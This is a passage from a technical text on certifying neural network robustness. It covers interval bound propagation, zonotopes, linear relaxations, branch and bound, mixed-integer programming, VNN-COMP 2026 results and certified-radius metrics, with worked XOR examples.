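The figures for random networks may not hold after training, because training changes the weights. To measure tightness in trained ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues compared how fast the true range and the IBP range initially grow as ε rises from zero. They checked this approximation against exact calculations for a small digit classifier. The mean error was at most about 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

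They then measured a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After training against attacks with ε = 2/255, the network's tightness was 0.001, so the IBP range was about a thousand times as wide as the true range. With ε = 8/255, the tightness was 0.007. Training on the interval bounds raised these values to 0.80 and 0.98 but reduced accuracy.

These figures suggest that most of the slack in IBP's bounds comes from lost cancellation among units that never switch, as at (1, 1) in the XOR network, rather than from unstable units. In the tiny boxes where the measurement applies, no unit is unstable, yet the bounds are already a thousand times too wide. For the networks and values of ε common in this research, only about 1% of units are unstable.

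In untrained ReLU networks, tightness fell with width and depth, as the theory predicts. In networks of 3 to 13 layers trained on interval bounds, tightness dropped quickly up to 7 layers and then rose again. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width lowered tightness only gradually. The exponential loss of tightness with depth is therefore a property of random weights, and training can partly undo it.

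### Every continuous function has a network with nearly exact bounds

Two networks can compute the same function and have different interval bounds. Baader and colleagues proved in 2019 that for every network with wide bounds, there is another that computes nearly the same function and has nearly exact bounds. More generally, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f. The network depends on δ but not on the box.

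The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network adds up "bumps" and caps the total at 1. A bump is a function that equals 1 on one cell block of a fine grid and falls to 0 just outside it. For a given input box, a slice's interval output is exactly 1 if f is well above the slice everywhere in the box, and exactly 0 if f is well below it everywhere. Only slices near the true minimum and maximum can have the wrong bounds. The cap limits each error to the height of one slice, so the total error stays within δ.

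The cut-off also works on the XOR problem. Two ReLUs in sequence make a step that rises from 0 to 1 with slope k around t = 1/2:

S(t) = 1 − max(0, 1 − k max(0, t − 1/2 + 1/(2k)))

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for this step. Let t = x₁ + x₂, and replace the score of "different" by S(t) − S(t − 1), with k at least 1. The new network has the same scores as the old one on all four 0/1 inputs, and its class still changes where t crosses 0.5 and 1.5. The true robust radius is therefore still 1/4 at each of these inputs.

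The certified radius is now also 1/4 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). At (1, 0), t lies in [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε]. As long as the box reaches into the sloping parts of the steps,

S(t) is at least 1/2 + k(1/2 − 2ε)

S(t − 1) is at most 1/2 − k(1/2 − 2ε)

so the score of "different" is at least 2k(1/2 − 2ε). This exceeds 1/2 when ε is below 1/4 − 1/(8k). With k = 1, the network computes the same function as the original for every t between 0 and 2, yet its certified radius is 1/8 instead of 1/12. With k = 10 the certified radius is 0.2375, and with k = 100 it is 0.24875.

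In their 2019 paper, Baader and colleagues conclude from the theorem that if a complete verifier can certify an accurate network, then an equally accurate network exists that intervals can certify equally well. A failure to find one would then be due to limited capacity or the training method. But the theorem does not give a training method or limit the size of the network, and the construction can be enormous. A grid with only two cells along each of 784 pixel axes contains 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, blocks of full dimension, and each may need its own bump. "Equally well" also needs a qualification, because the tolerance δ can never be zero for some functions.

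### No network has exact bounds at every radius

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove an impossibility result for three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each of them for every radius below 1, even with one hidden layer. But for every ReLU network, of any depth or shape, there is one of these points and a radius below 1 for which interval analysis cannot prove the right label.

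The argument assumes a network that passes all of these tests. Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both −1 and 1. Since two different inputs share an output, the network is not invertible. Mirman and colleagues show that in this case, interval analysis gives an output range that contains 0 for some interval strictly inside (−1, 1). The proof for the middle point therefore fails at some radius below 1, which contradicts the assumption.

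To show that such a smaller interval exists, the proof builds the network from elementary steps (copying, multiplying by a constant, adding, ReLU) and checks that the claim still holds after each one. For addition, for example, if two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the centre of the smallest box around them has that sum too, so the shared value appears well inside the box. Other steps of the proof trace this smaller box back to the input. The journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), focuses on non-invertible functions and shows that no network for such a function can have precise interval bounds everywhere.

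The result also applies to XOR. Suppose a ReLU network's two scores tie at (0.75, −0.25) and (1.25, 0.25), which are opposite corners of the box with radius 0.25 around (1, 0). The interval bounds on the score difference must then already include 0 for some smaller box, so IBP certifies a radius strictly below 0.25 at (1, 0). The steep XOR networks come arbitrarily close to this limit but never reach it.

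The two theorems do not conflict, because the choice of network can depend on the radius. For each radius below the limit, there is a network that interval analysis can certify at that radius, but no single network works for all such radii. On the three-point problem, interval analysis can certify one network at a radius of 0.99 and a steeper network at 0.999.

Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the large gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. In 2021, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this explanation. It shows that some radius below the limit must fail, but not how far below, and the loss can be tiny. A benchmark uses one fixed ε, and if that ε is less than half the distance between differently labelled images, the theorem does not rule out a perfect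 result. The difficulty of finding a suitable network is a more plausible obstacle. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof by Zi Wang and colleagues that translating arbitrary networks into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

The limit is much stronger for networks with only one hidden layer. Here the points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. For any radius α between 0 and 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at that radius if there are at least 2/α + 5 points (with 2/α rounded up). This threshold is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

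Each hidden unit contributes a ramp, which stays on for all inputs to one side of its starting point. To move up and down between labels, the network must keep adding ramps that reverse the slope, so many ramps are on together at one end of the row of points. Their slopes nearly cancel in the true function, but IBP adds their absolute values, and the total eventually exceeds the score of 1.

A second hidden layer avoids this build-up, because a step made from two ReLUs goes flat again after it rises. If the steps all fit into the gaps between the boxes, each one is constant on every box and adds no width. Two hidden layers can therefore handle any number of alternating points at any fixed radius below 1. The one-layer theorem has little bearing on modern deep classifiers, but it explains why the original XOR network, which has a single hidden layer, has more slack than the version built from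 steps.

### Tighter relaxations have limits too

Some of these limits are specific to intervals. Linear relaxations bound each unit by linear functions of earlier units, so they keep some of the dependencies that intervals discard. Baader, Müller and colleagues studied which piecewise linear functions of one variable can be represented by a network with exact bounds on every interval. IBP allows this for all functions that only rise or only fall, but not for simple V-shaped functions such as |x|. Common linear relaxations also allow it for |x| and every other convex function of this kind.

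With two inputs, even linear relaxations can give inexact bounds for a function as simple as max(x, y). The network y + max(0, x − y) computes this function with a single ReLU. On the square [0, 1]², its true maximum is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation, which uses the tightest convex description of each ReLU separately, gives 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is surprising because the function never decreases in either input, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range there.

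Bounds can be too wide even when a method describes several units jointly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies the best possible method of this type, which finds the smallest convex set containing the possible outputs of each whole layer. In the paper's example, the first layer and its ReLUs map a square to a triangle with two spikes, with tips at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The point (1, 1) is not in this set, but it lies halfway between the tips, so every convex set that contains both tips also contains it. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on the true set but 0 at (1, 1), so the method cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

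For any given input region, there are networks for which the gap between the computed bounds and the true range is arbitrarily large. This result still holds if the method treats any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and it extends to sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent activations. It doesn't apply to every network for a given function, since every continuous piecewise linear function has some network for which a method of this type gives exact bounds. Splitting the input region into smaller convex parts can also make the bounds exact.

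## Tighter bounds, input splitting and exact verification

IBP stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit and ignores how units depend on each other. Tighter methods keep track of some of these dependencies, and exact methods divide the problem into cases until each case has a definite answer. Both need more computation, so many verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute and use slower ones only when the quick bounds fail to prove robustness.

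In the formulas below, t is the input to a ReLU unit and [l, u] is its range. As before, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = a − 1 are the hidden sums of the XOR network, and f = h₁ − 2h₂ is its score for "different".

### Symbolic intervals

A symbolic interval stores each unit's value as a formula in the network's inputs and fills in the input ranges only at the end. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that simplifying these formulas gives a more precise range for each unit. In the XOR network at (1, 1), the simplified formula 2 − x₁ − x₂ gives the exact range of f, so the certified radius rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

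With 784 input pixels, this method stores 784 coefficients and a constant for each unit, while IBP stores two bounds. In a fully connected network, it takes roughly 400 times as much computation as IBP.

No single affine formula describes an unstable unit, so the simplest version of the method replaces the unit with its range [0, u], which discards its dependence on the inputs. At (1, 0) this happens to h₂, whose range is [0, 2ε]. The lower bound on f is then 1 − 2ε − 4ε = 1 − 6ε, no better than IBP's.

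### Zonotopes and affine arithmetic

A zonotope also keeps a formula for unstable units, but adds a variable for the error. It represents each unit's value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, variables that can take any value in [−1, 1]. Units that share a symbol vary together. At (1, 0) the inputs are 1 + εe₁ and εe₂. Affine layers only rescale and add the coefficients, so they lose no precision.

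For an unstable ReLU, the method encloses the function between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is λt and the upper one is λ(t − l). The formula for the output follows the line halfway between them, and a new symbol covers the distance to either side. For h₂ at (1, 0), the range of b is [−2ε, 2ε] and the slope is 1/2, so

h₂ = b/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e₃

f = (1 + b) − 2h₂ = 1 − ε − εe₃

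The score lies in [1 − 2ε, 1], which is exactly its true range. The b in the first hidden unit cancels the b in the second.

Zonotopes lose information because every unstable unit gets its own error symbol, even when the errors are linked. Suppose two units both compute max(0, t) for the same t in [−1, 1]. Their difference is always 0, but the zonotope gives it the range [−1/2, 1/2] because their error symbols differ. IBP gives a wider range, [−1, 1]. For a single unit, a zonotope can be looser than a box, because the formula for h₂ allows values down to −ε although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

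Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, propose two such replacements for IBP from the older literature on rigorous computation. One is affine arithmetic, the calculation with noise symbols just described. They class it as a special case of Taylor models, which approximate a function by a polynomial plus a bounded error, but they keep only the linear terms. The other is doubleton arithmetic, which describes a set of values as

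x + Cr + Qq,

where r and q range over boxes. The matrix C carries the linear effect of the input noise, and Q carries the accumulated errors in a coordinate system chosen to fit them closely. Doubletons also pass through affine layers without loss. However, their cost grows with the cube of the widest hidden layer, and even a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 took unacceptably long.

To test the bounds, Krukowski and colleagues chose points near the boundary between two classes and measured the width of the network's output range. They compared it with the smallest box around the outputs of 1,000 random inputs, which can only underestimate the true range. Affine arithmetic gave bounds close to this box on several digit classifiers. IBP often gave a width of 1 for the class probabilities, which is the full range a probability can take. The gap was largest in networks with standard training.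 Krukowski and colleagues present the widths in graphs without certified radii, so the results don't show how many more decisions affine arithmetic can prove stable.

The certified radius also depends on the slope used in the ReLU step. For speed, the paper uses λ² instead of λ. At (1, 0) the slope is then 1/4, the lower bound on f is 1 − 4ε, and the certified radius is 1/8. This is larger than IBP's 1/12 but half the radius obtained from parallel lines with slope λ.

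### Linear relaxations

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, bound each ReLU by one line above and one below, and the lines need not be parallel. ReLU is convex, so between l and u it never rises above the straight line that joins its end points (l, 0) and (u, u). When l is below 0 and u above 0, this gives

max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

max(0, t) ≥ αt, for any α from 0 to 1.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), who introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, set α to 0 if u ≤ −l and to 1 otherwise, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lines. Keeping both lower lines would give tighter bounds, but the number of constraints could explode from layer to layer.

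To bound a score from below, one writes it in terms of the last hidden layer, then replaces each unit with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each unit with a negative coefficient by its upper line. This gives a formula in terms of the previous layer, and repeating the step leads back to the inputs. One fills in the input ranges only at the end, so coefficients can cancel across all the layers.

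In the XOR network at (1, 0), h₂ has a coefficient of −2, so the lower bound on f needs its upper line. With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, this line is b/2 + ε. Since h₁ = a = 1 + b,

f ≥ a − 2(b/2 + ε) = a − b − 2ε = 1 − 2ε.

This exceeds 0.5 for every ε below 1/4, so the relaxation recovers the true robust radius.

| Method | Radius at (0, 0) | Radius at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Radius at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
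| IBP | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Symbolic intervals | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Zonotope with slope λ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Linear relaxation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| True robust radius | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Here α affects only the upper bound on f. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give 1 + 2ε, while α = 1/2 gives the exact value 1. No fixed rule for choosing α is best for every quantity, so a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the program that won the competition described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

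Most of the computation goes into bounding the hidden layers. The lines depend on l and u, so every hidden unit must be bounded before the scores can be. A layer of 500 units needs 500 separate calculations back to the input. The training method CROWN-IBP avoids this work by using IBP to compute the hidden ranges.

Linear relaxations lose precision when several upper lines are loose at the same point. Singh and colleagues give a network whose two inputs lie in [−1, 1] and whose first layer computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of the sum of these two units is 2, but IBP bounds it by 4. The linear relaxation bounds it by 3, because the two units' upper lines add up to x₁ + 2.

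Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much a better choice of lines could help in general by solving the best possible relaxation of this kind exactly. This relaxation keeps the upper line and both lower lines for every ReLU, which together form a triangle. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, some with standard and some with robust training. The optimal relaxation certified only slightly larger radii than a faster existing method. The smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. Part of that gap may be due to weak attacks, but Salman and colleagues also compared the relaxation with exact results for test error at a fixed ε, and it closed little of the gap there too.

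### Looking at more than one sum at a time

The triangle is the best convex description of a ReLU in terms of its input sum t. One can do better by using the separate terms of that sum. In the example of Singh and colleagues, x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1 and at most 1, so

max(0, x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂

max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂

Adding these two inequalities gives a bound of 2, the true maximum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops bounds of this type for general ReLU units and reports that they prove substantially more than the triangle does. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so a practical method has to select the few that tighten the result.

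Other relaxations describe several units together. At (1, 1), for example, they can restrict the XOR network's two hidden units to the line segment they actually occupy. The number of constraints is again a problem, because it can grow exponentially when a method allows arbitrary convex polyhedra. Verifiers therefore use small groups of units or, like α,β-CROWN, add a limited number of cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude impossible combinations. However many units a convex relaxation covers, it can't exclude an impossible combination that lies between two possible ones, so closing the remaining gap requires splitting.

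### Splitting the input box

One can prove a box stable by cutting it into smaller boxes and proving each of them stable. This helps because interval bounds tighten as boxes shrink. At (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, the true minimum of f is 0.6, above the required 0.5, so the classification is stable. But IBP's lower bound on the whole box is 1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.2, which is far too low to prove it.

Suppose one cuts each input range into n equal parts and runs IBP on all n² sub-boxes. The lowest bound comes from the corner where both inputs are largest. There the sum a lies between 1 + 2ε − 4ε/n and 1 + 2ε, and both units are on (for n of at least 2), so IBP gives

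f ≥ (1 + 2ε − 4ε/n) − 2(2ε) = 1 − 2ε − 4ε/n.

The term 4ε/n is the remaining slack. With ε = 0.2 and n = 8, the bound is exactly 0.5, which allows a tie, so the proof just fails. With n = 9, the bound is about 0.511, and all 81 sub-boxes pass.

Cutting every part of the box equally finely wastes computation. Starting with the whole box and quartering only the pieces that fail completes the proof in 33 runs of IBP and leaves 25 pieces of different sizes. Most of the small pieces lie near the corner where the bound is lowest.

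Even so, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting each input's range into nine parts produces 81 boxes for two inputs and 59,049 for five. For an image of 784 pixels, just halving every range produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Splitting the ranges of only a few pixels does little to tighten the bounds. In a sum of 784 inputs with equal weights, halving one input's range reduces the radius of the sum by about 0.06%.

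### Branch and bound on unstable units

For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on unstable units instead. They consider one case in which the unit is off and another in which it is on. In either case the unit is affine, so its relaxation error disappears. The XOR network at (1, 0) has a single unstable unit, which makes two cases:

h₂ off: f = a, which is at least 1 − 2ε

h₂ on: f = 2 − a, which is at least 1 − 2ε

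With ε = 0.2, both bounds are 0.6. Two cases with symbolic intervals thus replace the 81 sub-boxes and give the exact minimum.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure in larger networks. It computes a bound for the whole problem and, if the bound is too weak, splits the problem into two subproblems, one with an unstable unit fixed on and the other with it fixed off. A subproblem is finished once its bound proves stability. If all units are fixed and the subproblem is still unresolved, linear programming solves it exactly. Fixing a unit on or off can also tighten the bounds on other units. α,β-CROWN uses a method called β-CROWN to build these conditions into the linear bounds, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

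The worst case is still exponential, now in the number of unstable units. Branch and bound is fast only when its bounds prune most branches early, so the quality of the relaxation matters even for exact methods. NeuralSAT, another verifier in the competition, also records combinations of unit states it has ruled out so it can skip them in other branches.

Input splitting remains useful for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on large ones, and another, CORA, splits both at once.

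### Mixed-integer programming

The on-or-off choice can also go directly into an optimisation problem. For an unstable unit with output h, one adds a variable z that must be 0 or 1 and the conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ uz, h ≤ t − l(1 − z).

These constraints force h = t when z = 1 and h = 0 when z = 0. Together with the affine equations and the perturbation box, they describe the network exactly. A general-purpose solver then minimises the margin. For the XOR network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.3, the minimum of f is 0.4, and the solver returns an input that attains it, such as (0.7, −0.3). The score of "same" there is 0.6, so this input is a counterexample.

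If z may take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits on h meet at z = (t − l)/(u − l), so h can be at most u(t − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. Dropping the whole-number condition therefore turns the exact problem into the triangle relaxation, which a linear programming solver can solve much faster. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this relaxation as the natural way to scale up, since exact solvers often cannot handle large networks. The relaxed problem gives a sound but incomplete test.

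Stable units need no z, so tight ranges make the exact problem smaller. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, after tightening the ranges with α-CROWN. Training also greatly affects how long verification takes. Salman and colleagues note that the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues published in 2019 was fast on networks trained with a linear relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones.

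### The methods on the same networks

The competition ran intervals, linear relaxation and exact verification on the same problems. Agate, an early version of a new verifier, combined IBP with input splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, while α,β-CROWN added branch and bound. On the four benchmarks below, α,β-CROWN either proved each property or found a counterexample, so the number it proved serves as the total number of true properties.

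| Benchmark | Inputs | IBP with input splitting | Linear relaxation, no splitting | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| Controller approximation | 4 | 0 | 14 | 59 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

The ACAS Xu results are the most relevant to conventionally trained networks. Katz and colleagues studied these networks in 2017, before training on interval bounds became common, so probably no one had optimised them for tight bounds. The benchmark has 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. IBP with splitting proved 61% of the true properties and linear relaxation proved 39%. Only Agate, the IBP verifier, could split the inputs. The gap therefore suggests that with five inputs, many loose bounds on small boxes can prove more than one tight bound on a large box. It doesn't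 mean that intervals are tighter than linear bounds.

The opposite happened on the malware classifiers, which have thousands of inputs. Input splitting proved nothing there, while a single linear relaxation proved almost everything. A small number of inputs does not guarantee success either, since Agate scored zero on the four-input controller. The comparison is also limited because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, Agate was unfinished, and the ACAS Xu properties cover wide regions of flight conditions rather than small noise around one input.

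*SoK* (2020), a survey that also benchmarked more than 20 approaches, compared the share of test images that each method could certify. Complete verifiers did best on small models but were too slow on larger ones, where linear relaxations usually did best because the looser methods certified almost nothing. IBP did well on networks trained for it with CROWN-IBP. These findings date from 2022 at the latest, and branch and bound has since become practical for larger networks.

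### What current verifiers can settle

The 2026 competition included 3,373 instances in its main track, and 13 programs took part. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances (about 94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines zonotopes, linear relaxations, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

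The total depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of the instances concern the sentence classifiers, which have only 128 hidden units. Without those instances, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. On larger image classifiers, it settled 160 of 200 instances for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and 123 of 200 for small vision transformers. It also proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The number of parameters therefore predicts difficulty poorly, since difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and how many units are unstable within it.

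A "proved" result in these tables is what the program reported. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept the result unless another program finds a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, yet even α,β-CROWN was penalised once. Rounding errors can make a verifier give wrong answers even when its method is mathematically sound. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition.

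Some cases remain hard to verify even for networks trained to be certifiable. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, about 5%. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks and was highest for a wide CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 2/255.

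## From bounds to a robustness score for an input and a test set

A verifier either proves or fails to prove that a classification is robust at one value of ε. To score an input, one repeats the check with different values and looks for the largest ε at which the proof succeeds. The scores of many inputs describe the robustness of the network as a whole.

### The certified radius of one input

The search for the certified radius goes as follows.

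1. Run the network on the original input. If its class is wrong, there is no correct decision to certify, and the input counts as a failure at every ε.
2. Choose an ε and compute a lower bound on the margin over the perturbation box.
3. If the bound is positive, ε is proved, so try a larger value. Otherwise try a smaller one.
4. Keep testing the point halfway between the largest ε proved and the smallest ε that failed, until the two are close enough. This is called bisection.

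For the XOR network at (1, 0), IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 12ε. A search between 0 and 0.5 starts like this:

| ε tested | Lower bound on the margin | Result | Range left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2 | fails | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | −0.5 | fails | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | proved | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 0.09375 | −0.125 | fails | 0.0625 to 0.09375 |
| 0.078125 | 0.0625 | proved | 0.078125 to 0.09375 |

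The remaining range contains the limit of 1/12, or about 0.0833. The score to report is the lower end, 0.078, because it is the largest value proved so far. Ten steps narrow the range to a width of less than 0.0005 and take about as much computation as 20 ordinary runs of the network.

### When bisection can miss a larger radius

Bisection assumes that if the proof fails at one ε, it also fails at every larger one. This holds for IBP because Gowal and colleagues define each unit's bounds as its minimum and maximum over the previous layer's ranges. A larger ε gives input ranges that contain the old ones. Taking the minimum and maximum over larger ranges cannot raise the minimum or lower the maximum, so the ranges in every later layer also contain the old ones. The lower bound on the margin therefore never increases as ε grows.

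Linear relaxations don't always behave this way, because the slopes of their lines can depend on the box. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, one hidden unit h = max(0, x − 0.7) and a margin of h + 0.1. The margin is never below 0.1, so the decision at x = 0.8 is stable for every ε. DeepPoly's rule sets the lower slope α to 1 only if the unit's range extends further above zero than below it.

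- With ε = 0.3, x lies in [0.5, 1] and x − 0.7 in [−0.2, 0.3]. The rule gives α = 1, so the lower bound on h is −0.2 and the bound on the margin is −0.1. The proof fails.
- With ε = 0.5, x lies in [0.3, 1] and x − 0.7 in [−0.4, 0.3]. The rule gives α = 0, so the lower bound on h is 0 and the bound on the margin is 0.1. The proof succeeds.

A search that tests 0.3 first will then try smaller values and end near 0.2, although the same method can prove stability at 0.5. The result is still sound, because the search reports only values of ε for which it has proved stability. Fixing α in advance for every unstable unit solves the problem. The upper line is higher over a wide range than over a narrower one, so a larger box can then only add to the values that the relaxation allows. Another remedy is to compute the IBP bounds as well and keep the better of the two. In this example, IBP proves stability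 at every ε.

### Certified accuracy and its curve

Certified accuracy at a given ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method proves stable. If the certified radius of every input is known, this share can be found for any ε by counting the correctly classified inputs whose radius is at least ε. Plotted against ε, certified accuracy starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises. If the four 0/1 inputs of the XOR network serve as the test set, the IBP curve stays at 100% until ε reaches 1/12, then drops to 25%, and falls to zero at 1/4. The curve for the true radii stays at 100% until ε reaches 1/4.

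Some papers instead report the verified error rate, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy. For example, Gowal and colleagues report a verified error rate of 8.05% at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which means a certified accuracy of 91.95%.

A single value of ε can be misleading when one compares networks. The following radii are invented.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Certified at ε = 0.02 | Certified at ε = 0.05 |
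|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 100% | 20% |
| Network B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 60% | 60% |

Network A is more robust at 0.02, and network B is more robust at 0.05. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, found a similar reversal in ranking between two real MNIST classifiers. The first had higher robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 (94.8% against 93.9%) but lower robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 (40.4% against 71.9%). They used a complete verifier, so the reversal is not due to loose bounds.

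The percentages must refer only to images that each network classified correctly, because the second network got at most 935 of its 1,000 images right. Leaving out misclassified inputs is common, but it favours inaccurate networks. Counting them as failures would widen the first network's lead at 0.012, but the second network would still score higher at 0.04.

An average radius doesn't depend on a chosen ε, but it can be high even when some inputs have small radii. In the invented table, network B has the higher average, 0.06 against 0.042, although two of its five inputs fail at 0.02. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues) instead proposes fixing the tolerated share of failures, say at 5%, and reporting the largest ε at which failures stay within that limit. Despite its name, this measure is a radius, not a difference between scores. The tolerated failure rate still has to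 be chosen, but that may be easier than choosing an amount of noise per pixel.

A score from a small test set is also uncertain. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen images pass, the share for all such images could easily be 9 percentage points higher or lower. In their experiments, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, or about 100 if they assumed a particular shape for the distribution of radii. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) derives how many points must be checked before local results support a probabilistic guarantee for the whole network.

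### A small certified radius does not show that a decision is fragile

A certified radius depends on both the true robust radius and the share of it that the method can prove. For the XOR network at (1, 0), IBP's score of 1/12 is a third of the true radius. A different network with exact bounds and a true radius of 1/12 would have the same score, although a third as much noise would be enough to change its decision.

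The same problem occurs with real images. In the tutorial *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, IBP certifies only a very small share of MNIST test images for a normally trained network, with noise of 0.01 per pixel. Zonotopes certify many more, according to the same tutorial. The network's robustness does not depend on the method used to measure it, so at least part of the low score comes from the interval bounds.

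An attack helps to separate the two causes. If it succeeds just above the certified radius, the decision is that fragile and the bound is nearly tight. If it succeeds only at a much larger ε, either cause is possible, and a complete verifier can decide between them if it finishes in time. To save computation, one can run IBP on every input, attack the inputs it fails to certify, and run the complete verifier only on those where the attack also fails.

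At a fixed ε, each test input then belongs to one of four groups: misclassified, proved stable, broken by an attack, or undecided. The true robust accuracy is at least the proved share and at most the proved and undecided shares together. For the XOR network, IBP with an attack gives these results:

| ε | Proved stable | Broken | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
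| 0.2 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 25% to 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.2 no attack can succeed, and a complete verifier would prove all four inputs stable. A paper that reported only the certified accuracy of 25% would make the network look far weaker than it is. A paper that reports certified accuracy should therefore also state the share of undecided inputs, the method and its time limit.

### Early measures of pointwise robustness

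Researchers used the true robust radius as a measure before interval methods became common for neural networks. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, called it pointwise robustness and derived two statistics from it. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average radius of those inputs, so a lower value is worse. A network can do well on frequency but badly on severity if it fails on few inputs but tiny changes are enough to make it fail on them.

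Bastani and colleagues wanted to judge networks by something other than the attack used to train them, so they estimated the radius with linear programming. They kept every ReLU in the state it has at the original input, which makes the network linear, and searched the region where those states hold for the nearest input that gets the second-ranked class. The nearest class change may lie outside this region or involve another class, so the estimate can be larger than the true radius but never smaller, which is the opposite of IBP's error.

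On a small MNIST classifier, with ε = 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, an older search algorithm gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, while linear programming gave 7.15%. Further training on examples found by the older algorithm reduced the frequency by a quarter, to 0.99%, as measured by that algorithm, but only to 6.97% as measured by linear programming. Most of the apparent improvement came from using the same algorithm for training and testing. Further training on examples found by linear programming instead reduced the frequency to 5.03%, as measured by linear programming.

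### How true radii vary between inputs

Better verifiers made it possible to estimate the true radius of many inputs and study the distribution. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* for 12 fully connected MNIST networks without adversarial training. They call the true robust radius the critical ε. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, dropped the misclassified ones and searched a grid of ε values from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. They gave a complete branch-and-bound verifier up to an hour for each query.

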